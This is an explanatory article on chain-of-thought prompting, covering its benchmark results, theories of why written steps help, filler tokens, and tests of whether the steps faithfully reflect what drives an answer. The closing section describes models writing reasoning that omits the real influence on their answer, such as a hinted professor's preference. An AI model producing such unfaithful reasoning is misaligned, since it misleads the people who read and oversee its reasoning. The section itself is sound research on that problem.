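# Chain-of-thought prompting: generic step-by-step reasoning and domain-specific planning instructions

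## What is chain-of-thought prompting?

Chain-of-thought prompting means wording a request so that a language model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives its answer. A generic reasoning prompt can be used for any task; the best known is "Let's think step by step". Other prompts contain worked examples or instructions written for one kind of task. Those that specify which steps to take, and in what order, are domain-specific planning instructions. The technique got its name in 2022, when it more than doubled the scores of the largest models at the time on a test of school arithmetic.

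### Basic terms

A language model is a computer program trained to continue text. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and produces its output one token at a time. The prompt is the text that a user supplies. Many current models also handle images and program code, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) extends the term "language model" to them. Researchers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts.

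Fine-tuning and prompting are two common ways to fit a model to a task. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of the task, which changes the model's parameters. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged and relies only on the text the model reads. A few-shot prompt includes a few worked examples, which are sample questions with their answers, while a zero-shot prompt includes none. In direct answering, the model gives its answer without writing any steps first. Researchers compare these methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right.

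A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, usually through reinforcement learning (training that rewards outputs ending in a correct answer), to write a long chain of thought without being asked. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The experiments of 2021 and 2022 predate such models, so they measured the effect of prompting on models without that training. Whether telling a reasoning model how to think still helps is a separate question.

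### One problem, three ways

PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, answered the same question under three kinds of prompt: if Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces, how many pieces does she get? *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes the answer PaLM gave after seeing worked examples, and *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) includes the other two.

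- **Directly.** The prompt gave the question and then the words "The answer (arabic numerals) is". PaLM completed the sentence with 8.
- **After worked examples with steps.** The prompt opened with eight solved problems. In one, Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny and has 12 left, and the solution explains that he gave away 20 − 12 = 8. PaLM then solved Tracy's problem in the same manner: it converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided 48 by 6 and got 8.
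- **After "Let's think step by step".** The prompt held no examples, only the question and the phrase. PaLM wrote that it first needed the number of inches in 4 feet, worked out 48, divided by 6 and got 8.

All three answers are right, because the problem is easy enough for PaLM to answer at once. This was unusual for the benchmark that includes the wire problem. Kojima and colleagues found that PaLM was right both directly and with the phrase on 7.7% of problems, only with the phrase on 35.3%, only directly on 4.8%, and neither way on 52.1%. (Some of the 4.8% arose because the phrase occasionally made PaLM print blank lines.) One problem that PaLM solved only with the phrase was to total a bakery order of 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. With the phrase, PaLM worked out $204, $160 and $330 in turn and added them to get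 $694.

The benchmark is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built at OpenAI and presented in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It holds about 8,500 school word problems, about 7,500 for training and the rest for testing. Human writers wrote both the problems and their solutions, which are in ordinary language. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. The arithmetic is simple, so the difficulty lies in reading the question correctly and carrying several results forward without a mistake.

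Cobbe and colleagues already had evidence that the written steps mattered. Their 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems when they fine-tuned it on the full solutions, and 5.2% when they fine-tuned it to give only the final answer.

### Scratchpads

Before researchers knew how to prompt models for intermediate steps, they trained models to write them. Ling and colleagues did this for word problems in 2017. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the scratchpad, a stretch of text in which the model records intermediate results before its final answer. To add 29 and 57, for instance, the model first adds 9 and 7 and writes down a 6 and a carry of 1. It then adds 2, 5 and the carry, writes down an 8, and gives the sum, 86.

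Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models to add numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. On the longer numbers, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while the accuracy of models with one rose steadily with model size. The scratchpad also helped without fine-tuning. Prompted with four examples, a model of 137 billion parameters evaluated 20.1% of a set of polynomials correctly with a scratchpad and 8.8% without. A smaller model fine-tuned on the task reached 50.7% with a scratchpad and 31.8% without.

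Results were more uneven when the task was to predict the output of a Python program. The scratchpad listed each line as the program would execute it, with the value of every variable afterwards. On short artificial programs, few-shot accuracy rose from 11% to 26.5%, but only under a looser scoring rule. Under the original rule, the score was close to zero because the model kept using the wrong name for the final variable. On programs written by people, the scratchpad lowered accuracy until the model had trained on enough examples. A model fine-tuned on 374 tasks scored 5.1% with the scratchpad and 10.3% without it. After the researchers added about 17,000 programs that a model had generated, the scores were 17.3% with the scratchpad and 5.1% without it.

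The terms "scratchpad" and "chain of thought" overlap. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a scratchpad, where later steps retrieve stored intermediate values, from a chain of thought, where the values only appear in sequence. This distinction is hard to apply to word problems, because later sentences in a chain of thought also reuse earlier sums. A clearer difference is that someone had to design a scratchpad's format for each new task, whereas a chain of thought uses everyday language.

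### Worked examples with steps

Wei and colleagues at Google Research used no fine-tuning. They wrote eight word problems with step-by-step solutions by hand and placed them before each test question. For comparison, they ran the same eight problems with only the answers, so any difference in accuracy came from the steps. They used these eight problems for four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. For the fifth, AQuA, which is multiple choice, they used four solved problems from its training set.

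"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" tests the method on five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2. Besides arithmetic, it covers commonsense and symbolic tasks, with separate examples written for each. The commonsense tasks include judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, working out a date from a description, and choosing the actions a robot should take to meet a request. The symbolic tasks are artificial: joining the last letters of the words in a name, and tracking whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or have not flipped it.

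On GSM8K the accuracies were as follows. The sizes for GPT-3 are presumptions, because OpenAI had not published them.

| Model | Parameters | Examples with bare answers | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
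| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Codex | not given | 19.7% | 63.1% |

The largest PaLM model, given eight examples in its prompt, beat the previous best result of 55%. That result came from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on thousands of GSM8K problems and a second model trained to check its solutions.

Whether chain-of-thought prompting helped or hurt depended on model size. On GSM8K, every model below 10 billion parameters did worse with reasoning steps than without them. Wei and colleagues observed that the small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and they estimated that the technique begins to help at around 100 billion parameters. Their own table suggests a less clear threshold, since the technique tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion. The wire problem illustrates the effect of size. Given the same worked examples, PaLM at 62 billion parameters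 multiplied 4 feet by 6 inches and answered 24.

The size threshold is specific to the models of 2022 and how they were trained. Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated from their fine-tuning results that a model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of GSM8K. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported more than 80% with small models. Fine-tuning on synthetic problems with Python solutions raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 44.6% to 68.2%, and adding a second model to pick the best of several solutions accounted for the rest of the gain. The result shows that a small model can learn to write useful steps if its training data contain enough of them. It doesn't test prompting, because the models learned to write short programs instead of sentences.

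Gains also depended on the task. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step word problems, the largest PaLM's score rose from 42.2% to 94.7%. On single-operation problems, it scored 94.1% with or without chain-of-thought prompting, and the largest GPT-3's score fell by two points. In the commonsense group, PaLM's score rose from 80.5% to 95.4% on the sport sentences, where an unaided sports enthusiast scores 84%, but only from 78.1% to 79.9% on general multiple-choice questions. On the letter task, PaLM scored close to 100% when names had two words, as in the examples. It scored 63.0% on four-word names, where examples that gave only the answers did not work.

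### Which part of the technique does the work?

To find out, Wei and colleagues tested three altered versions of the prompt. The GSM8K figures below are for the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model, which scored 6.5% when the examples in the prompt gave only answers and 14.3% when they also showed the full reasoning steps.

In the first version, the examples showed only an equation before the answer, and LaMDA scored 5.4%. In one question, Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the second half. When asked for an equation, the model mixed up the minutes and the points and answered 6. When it reasoned in sentences, it first found that Mike scored 5 points in the second half, then added the two halves to get 9. On MAWPS, an easier benchmark whose questions often translate directly into a calculation, the equation raised the score from 43.2% with bare answers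 to 50.1%, while full steps raised it to 57.9%.

The second version tested whether the model merely needs more computation before answering. Its examples replaced the steps with a row of dots as long as the equation would have been. LaMDA scored 6.4%, no better than with examples that gave only the answer. The third version's examples included the full reasoning, but placed it after the answer. This order should also have worked if the steps helped only by calling up relevant knowledge, but LaMDA scored 6.1%.

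The model improved only when it wrote meaningful steps before its answer. Later research has explained why in more detail. These numbers are small and come from a weak model, which solved only about one in seven GSM8K problems even with the full steps in its prompt, so they provide little evidence about stronger models.

The same study also tested examples written by different people. Two other members of the team wrote their own steps for the same eight problems, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% with them. It scored 11.1% with a deliberately terse version and about 12.6% with examples from GSM8K's training set. Every set beat examples that gave only the answers. The choice of author mattered far more on other tasks. LaMDA's accuracy on the coin task ranged from 99.6% with one writer's examples to 71.4% with another's. Two of the researchers failed to write steps that worked for reversing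 a list of five items, while a third wrote steps that solved the task perfectly. The success of text written for one task can therefore depend heavily on who writes it, which makes a phrase that doesn't have to be written for each task attractive.

### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo and Google, got models to reason step by step without worked examples. Their method uses two prompts. The first is the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model continues with its reasoning. The second repeats the first prompt and the model's reasoning, then adds the opening of a conclusion, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence, and a small program takes the first number in the completion. Prompts with worked examples don't need this second prompt because the examples already show the model how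 to end its response.

They tested the phrase on twelve benchmarks, mainly with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. Compared with direct answering, the phrase raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 0.2% to 57.6% on a four-word version of the letter task. PaLM improved similarly on GSM8K, from 12.5% to 43.0%. The phrase made little difference on two sets of easy word problems, and it lowered accuracy on commonsense multiple choice from 68.8% to 64.6%, where the model often found several options acceptable and didn't choose one.

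Some of the reported gains are due in large part to a poor baseline. On the coin task, direct answering scored 12.8%, although random guessing between yes and no would get about half right. The low score was caused by the wording used to ask for the answer. With the plainer ending "The answer is", direct answering scored 53.8% and the step-by-step phrase scored 87.8%, which reduced the gain from 79 percentage points to 34. Changing the ending made little difference on MultiArith and GSM8K.

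The researchers also compared sixteen phrases, on MultiArith only. A selection:

| Text placed before the model's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
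| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| *(nothing: direct answering)* | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

Irrelevant text did not help, so the gain did not come merely from adding words to the prompt. The single word "First," did almost as well as "Let's think step by step", presumably because it is hard to continue from it without listing steps. The top few phrases differed only slightly, and were tested on one benchmark with one model, so the results give no reason to prefer one of them elsewhere.

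### The first contest between generic and task-written prompts

Wei and colleagues had reported no zero-shot results. Kojima and colleagues were the first to test a generic prompt against examples written for the task, and they used Wei's own eight examples to do it. With text-davinci-002 the results were:

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, no examples | 17.7% | 10.4% |
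| Eight examples with bare answers | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Two examples with steps | 84.8% | 41.3% |
| Eight examples with steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |
| Eight examples with steps, each opening with the phrase | 92.8% | 51.5% |

All eight task-written examples together beat the phrase by 14.3 percentage points on MultiArith and 8.0 on GSM8K. Most of the improvement over direct answering, though, came from getting the model to write any steps at all, since the phrase alone added 61 points on MultiArith and 30 on GSM8K. Two examples with steps beat the phrase by only 0.6 points on GSM8K, or about eight of the 1,319 problems in the test set. The examples also did better with PaLM, scoring 56.9% on GSM8K against 43.0% for the phrase. When the researchers had PaLM solve each problem 40 times and took the most common answer, the gap narrowed, with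 scores of 74.4% for the examples and 70.1% for the phrase.

The worked examples did better partly because they showed the model where to stop. When prompted with the phrase instead, text-davinci-002 sometimes reached the right answer but continued reasoning and gave a wrong one. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at $9 each, rides the ferris wheel and has 4 tickets left. The model correctly found that the ride had cost $81, but then subtracted this from the $117 he had paid for all the tickets and answered 36. With the worked examples in its prompt, it stopped at 81. In other cases, the model given the phrase only restated the question.

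The advantage vanished when the examples came from a different kind of task. When Kojima and colleagues put solved multiple-choice commonsense questions before the MultiArith problems, accuracy fell to 27.0%, compared with 78.7% for the generic phrase. The same examples did less harm on AQuA, which is also multiple choice. Accuracy there was 31.9%, compared with 33.5% for the phrase and 39.0% for examples that matched the task. Evidently, the form of the example answers strongly influenced the model's output.

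In both studies, the text written for the task consisted of solved problems. A solved problem shows a model the steps, tone, length and form of an answer together, so these comparisons cannot separate their effects. Neither study's comparison included a domain-specific planning instruction, which would name the steps for a kind of problem without solving one.

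## Why can writing out steps change the answer?

Researchers have found two reasons why writing out steps can improve a model's answer, even though the steps add no information beyond the question and the model's training. Writing steps lets the model carry out longer computations than it could if it had to answer at once. It also lets the model reach a conclusion through links it learned well when it learned the direct connection badly or not at all. Another possibility is that the content of the steps hardly matters and any additional tokens would help as much. Recent experiments support that idea for some problems and some models, but not as a general explanation.

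### A fixed amount of work per token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which convert each token into a list of numbers and pass the list through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. In every layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network processes the result. The numbers move only upward through the stack, so layer 10 cannot use an intermediate result from layer 40, either at the same token or at any later one.

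Writing out steps lets a model do more sequential work than a single pass through its layers allows. A model with 60 layers that answers immediately performs about 60 stages of work in sequence, however long the question is. If it writes 100 tokens first, it makes 100 further passes. Each token it writes becomes input to the first layer, so every layer can work on it, and each pass can build on the one before.

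The restriction shows up in trained models. To answer "In which country was the author of *Frankenstein* born?", a model must find the author and then her birthplace. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on such questions by Biran and colleagues, who found that early layers identify the linking fact (here, the author) and later layers use it. Many wrong answers arose because the model identified the link in too late a layer. Biran and colleagues could correct some of these errors by copying the late result back into an earlier layer, which is roughly what a written step does. The survey also covers work by Cabannes and colleagues, who found attention heads that read the interim result the model has just written and carry it into the next step.

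### A serial task worked by hand

Five books, A to E, stand on a shelf, and a list of instructions rearranges them. The instruction "2 3 1 5 4" means that the first place receives the book now in place 2, the second place receives the book now in place 3, and so on. Four instructions give the following orders:

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| *(start)* | A B C D E |
| 2 3 1 5 4 | B C A E D |
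| 3 1 4 2 5 | A B E C D |
| 5 4 3 2 1 | D C E B A |
| 2 3 1 5 4 | C E D A B |

Each row depends only on the row above it and one instruction, so the work per row stays the same however many instructions the list has. A model that writes out the rows therefore needs only a few layers to compute each one.

A model that must answer at once has to combine the instructions internally. It could merge them in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, until one instruction remains. That takes two rounds for four instructions and about ten for a thousand. The number of rounds grows with the list, but the model has a fixed number of layers. Order doesn't matter when adding a long list of numbers modulo 7, so a model can count how often each number occurs and combine the counts in a fixed number of stages. Counts aren't enough for the books, because swapping two instructions generally changes the result.

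### What the theorems establish

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of written tokens. Their starting point is a class of problems called TC⁰. It contains the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input, if the circuit may do a great deal of work side by side within each stage. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside this class. The results for an input of n tokens are:

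| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more; still not whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| About n | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including the book problem |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time |

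The proof for the third row resembles the table of books. The transformer writes the machine's current state as a token. At the next token, it uses attention to find the next input symbol and the small network to look up which state follows. To imitate a general computer, which also has a memory, the transformer writes down each change to the memory and uses attention to find the latest change at the location it needs. What a transformer can compute this way is limited, because an ordinary program can reproduce what it does with t written tokens in time roughly proportional to (n + t)². Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of tokens is probably impractical.

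These statements assume that the numbers inside the transformer can become slightly more precise as the text grows. The constructions also use attention that gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and none to the others, and a modified form of normalization, the step that rescales the numbers. The claim that a transformer cannot solve the book problem without written steps also relies on a widely held but unproved conjecture in complexity theory. Most importantly, the constructions show that suitable parameters exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal state that this does not imply that a model can learn them.

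Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assume numbers of fixed precision, which is closer to real hardware. Without written steps, such a transformer is weaker still and cannot even tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. With T written tokens, it can evaluate any circuit made of T simple logic gates, by computing one gate per token and writing down the output. The catch is that the proof allows a different transformer for each input length and stores the circuit's wiring in the model itself. (The odd-or-even problem, known as parity, shows how much precision matters. Pan and colleagues list it as inherently serial, but Li and colleagues point out that a transformer of fixed depth can solve it if its precision grows with the length of the input.)

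Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on permutations of five items, the same problem as the books. They trained some models to give only the final answer and others to write each intermediate arrangement and read it back. They trained a control group to output the same intermediate arrangements while reading the instructions, but without reading them back, so it received the additional teaching without the additional computation. Only the models that wrote and reread their steps solved the task well. The others mostly scored around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options. On addition modulo 7, which does not need serial work, shallow models in the control group did well at moderate lengths, as expected, but the models with written steps were still better on long inputs.

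The experiment is good evidence that rereading matters on serial problems, but it doesn't settle why chain-of-thought prompting helps on school arithmetic. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that transformers of bounded depth cannot directly give correct answers to basic arithmetic and equation tasks. The proof concerns inputs that grow without limit, but a GSM8K problem has at most eight steps, and a large model has several times as many layers. When a large model can't answer such a short problem directly, the reason must lie at least partly in what it has learned.

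### Joining facts that seldom occur together

Even on a two-step question such as "What is the climate of France's capital?", a model may do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, attribute this to the local structure of the training text, in which each document covers a few closely connected things. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital but seldom describes the climate of Paris, which the page on Paris covers. A model therefore learns to connect France with Paris, and Paris with its climate, much better than it learns to connect France with that climate.

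To put the same idea in terms of probabilities, suppose that a variable A affects C only through B, and that a learner has often seen A with B and B with C, but rarely A with C. The learner cannot estimate P(C | A) directly from experience, but it can compute it by summing P(C | B) × P(B | A) over the possible values of B.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that writing out steps helps in a simple case, where variables form a chain, each depends only on the one before, and the learner sees only neighboring pairs. An ideal learner that directly estimates one variable from a distant one treats all values as equally likely, because it has never seen the two together. Its estimate is closer to the truth when it first works through the variables in between. They call this difference the reasoning gap.

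They then trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables linked at random. Each training sample showed only a cluster of nearby variables, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. The models had to estimate one variable in such a pair from the other. Models that first wrote values for intermediate variables came much closer to the true probabilities than models that answered directly. This gap disappeared when the samples showed nearly all the variables at once. Written steps also failed to make the estimates reliable when the clusters grouped variables that had little influence on each other, because the model then had no reliable relationships to combine. For pairs that did appear together in local samples, direct answers were almost perfect.

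Prystawski and colleagues found that making the model write irrelevant variables didn't improve its estimates. When they let it choose its own intermediate variables, it did about as well as when they gave it the ideal ones in the ideal order, so a prescribed plan added almost nothing in this setting. However, the worlds were very simple, and each model had trained only on the world they tested it on. The researchers consider the findings most relevant to zero-shot prompting and less relevant to prompts with worked examples.

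### Why repeated steps gain more

*When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) calculates how many worked examples a learner needs in a prompt. It treats a solution as a Markov chain, a sequence of T steps through k possible states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the rule for that step. The correct next state is the most probable one, and the correct answer is the most probable final state.

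The learner sees n examples that use the same sequence of rules as the question. Examples with bare answers show only the starting and final states, while examples with steps also show every state in between. In both cases, the learner counts which state followed which and picks the most frequent outcome. This is easier when the margin, the probability of the most likely outcome minus that of the second most likely, is larger.

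Suppose there are two states and each step leads to the right one 80% of the time. The margin between the probabilities of the right and wrong states is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 after one step. After two steps, the result is right if both steps went right or both went wrong, which has a probability of 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so the margin shrinks to 0.36, or 0.6². After four steps, the margin is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, because the final state is right 56.5% of the time and wrong 43.5% of the time.

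The number of observations needed to tell a split from an even one grows with the inverse square of the margin. The margin is 0.6 for an 80–20 split and 0.13 for a 56.5–43.5 split, so learning the four-step connection from its end points takes (0.6 / 0.13)², or about 21, times as many observations as learning one step.

Each of the three main results gives a number of examples that is enough to get the right answer for every starting state, except with a small probability δ. The last column applies these results to the four-step case with δ = 5%, both states equally common and all unspecified constants set to 1, so its figures show only relative size.

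| What the examples show | Sufficient number of examples, up to a constant | Four-step case |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | log(k/δ) / (μ · Δ_Q²) | 439 |
| Steps that each follow their own rule | log(Tk/δ) / (q · Δ²) | 28 |
| Steps that all follow the same rule | [1 / (T · π · Δ_P² · r) + 1 / (T · π² · r²)] · log(k/δ) | 9 |

In these formulas, Δ_Q is the margin from start to finish, Δ is the smallest margin of any step, and Δ_P is the margin of the shared rule. The symbols μ, q and π are the frequencies of the rarest state at the start, at any step, and in the long run, respectively. The correction r equals 1 if the starting states occur at their long-run frequencies, and is smaller otherwise.

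Written steps help more when they all use the same skill, because each step shows the same rule again. Ten examples with four such steps each show the rule 40 times. If the four steps need different skills, ten examples show each skill only ten times, and the learner must get all four right. A long sum that applies one carrying rule repeatedly is therefore a more favorable case than a problem that requires looking up a date, converting a currency and then applying a tax rule. Written steps can still help with the second problem because each step has a larger margin than the whole.

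That last condition can fail. Wang and colleagues give a two-step case in which the smallest margin at any step is 0.2 but the margin from start to finish is 0.28, so examples that give only the answer are more efficient. The theory also assumes that the most probable steps lead to the most probable answer, which excludes problems where they don't. For example, a first step might lead to state a with a probability of 40%, and to b or c with 30% each. From a, the outcome is X 60% of the time and Y otherwise, while b and c always lead to Y. Choosing the most likely step each time gives X, although Y is the outcome in 76% of cases.

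The theory has other limits. Each formula gives a number of examples that is guaranteed to be enough, but doesn't prove that fewer would fail, so comparing the formulas is only suggestive. The last formula gives no guarantee for short chains whose starting states are very unbalanced, because r can then drop to zero or below. The learner has only the examples in the prompt, whereas a real model also uses what it learned in training. The theory also treats the rule that applies at each step as already known, so it leaves out the choice of a plan, which is what a domain-specific planning instruction is meant to supply.

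Wang and colleagues tested the predictions with DeepSeek-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, on artificial two-step problems with 8 to 60 examples in the prompt. Examples with steps helped more when the rules were noisier and when both steps followed the same rule. With different rules, they sometimes didn't help at all. Two-step modular addition gave the same pattern. Llama-3-8B was tested on questions such as which city is the third largest in the second-largest state, and it also gained more from examples with steps when both rankings used population or both used area than when the question mixed them. None of these tests varied the number of steps, so they cannot show whether the advantage grows with T as predicted. In the artificial problems with different rules, the same letter could also stand for one rule in the first step and another in the second, which may have confused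 the model for reasons unrelated to the theory.

### Would any extra tokens do?

Both explanations so far require the written tokens to carry something useful. Experimenters can test this by replacing the steps with filler. The rows of dots did not help LaMDA, and later tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 also found no benefit from filler. But *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that filler can help in principle.

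Pfau and colleagues trained a transformer with 34 million parameters from scratch to tell whether any three items in a list add up to zero when each digit position is summed separately, modulo 10. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. The model solved this task perfectly when a row of dots separated the list from the answer, but failed on the longer lists without the dots. On a related task with pairs, it reached 94% with dots. The dots can help because the model can add one pair of items at each dot in one layer, then check in the next layer whether a third item completes the sum.

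The model does all of this work in parallel. A dot holds no intermediate result that the model could feed back into its first layer, so filler makes the computation wider but not deeper. Pfau and colleagues show that a transformer with a polynomial number of filler tokens remains within TC⁰, so filler is not expected to solve the book problem for long lists. The model also had difficulty learning to use the dots. It needed training examples that spelled out a parallel method, and did not learn from ordinary step-by-step solutions, in which each step depends on the last.

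Recent large models use filler without any such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt reported that Claude Opus 4.5, made to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately, improved from 45% to 51% when a sequence of numbers preceded its answer. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks found larger gains with openly available models on small systems of equations, where filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% and that of Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. On a task that required adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 gained only three percentage points. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on one task and not at all on addition. Filler placed before the question had no effect.

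Brauer and colleagues also looked inside the models. In the equation task, when DeepSeek V3 used filler, it formed the intermediate values in the same order as when it answered at once, from lower to higher layers, but spread them over the filler positions. When it wrote its reasoning in words, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. Filler thus gave the model more positions for its usual single pass, while written steps changed how it proceeded. When the researchers copied the internal values at the filler positions from one problem into another, the model's answer shifted toward the first problem's answer, which shows that those positions contributed.

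Extra tokens can therefore help without carrying any meaning, at least in some large models and on problems that a model can solve in one pass. Jin and colleagues reported in 2024 that longer steps in the worked examples improve accuracy, even if some of the reasoning is wrong. But their longer examples also contained new material, such as reminders to check the work, so the result doesn't show whether a longer chain of thought helps when the reasoning stays the same.

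Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, had 25 models answer the same questions many times. To keep the reasoning constant, they paired short and long answers in which the same model followed the same plan, with the long answer having at least 1.5 times as many tokens. Among thirteen reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the long answers were 0.5 percentage points less accurate, which is practically no difference. Five models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output gained 1.9 points. Models without reasoning training showed no reliable gain on MATH-500, though a few did on GSM8K, including a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that gained 7.9 points.

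Pairing answers by plan mattered because models tend to write more when they have trouble with a problem. In one Qwen model, longer answers were clearly less accurate overall, but this relationship almost vanished among answers with the same plan. Wang and Reid then examined the additional tokens and found that restating and elaborating were no more common in long answers that did better than their short partners than in those that did worse. In the DeepSeek models, checking a result or testing it in the original problem was more common in the long answers that did better, and the pattern for checking also held for the other reasoning models. This correlation does not prove that the checks produced the better answers.

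In a second experiment, Wang and Reid rewrote the reasoning of four smaller models in a short and a long version with the same facts and calculations, hid the numbers, and let the models finish the problem. The long version did better in 25 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark under at least one of two methods for checking that the versions matched. The typical gain was 1 to 4 percentage points, and many differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Filler of the same length produced none of the gain, which is compatible with the results for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 because those models are at least twenty times larger. Wang and Reid conclude that the content of the additional tokens matters more than their number. However, their comparisons cover only the effect of extra wording, because the short version already contained all the reasoning.

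## Does the answer depend on the steps the model writes?

Written steps can lead a model to an answer without reporting everything that influenced the answer. They can also give sound reasoning for an answer that the model would have given without them. Researchers therefore test both whether changing the steps changes the answer and whether the steps mention what produced it. This report uses "faithfulness" to mean the second.

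Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favors option B. A model may write an argument for B that does not mention the professor, then choose B because of that argument. The steps caused the answer, but they do not explain why the model argued for B.

### Cutting a chain short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model at Anthropic on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging about four sentences each. The researchers cut each chain off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model answer from each shortened version. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after all four, the last three made no difference to the answer.

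In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the altered sentence changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and answered 4.67%.

The dependence scores below are 0 if the change never affects the answer. They are higher when the change affects the answer more often and at more points in the chain.

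| Questions | Dependence, chain cut short | Dependence, mistake added | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
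| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Writing out steps changed fewer than 10% of the answers on the three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% on AQuA. Steps that affect the answer do not necessarily improve it. LogiQA had the second-highest share of changed answers, but its accuracy rose by only one percentage point, and on HellaSwag the steps made the answers worse.

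Larger models depended less on their steps. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues found the same pattern when models added up 2 to 16 numbers. Answers with and without steps matched more often for larger models and for easier sums.

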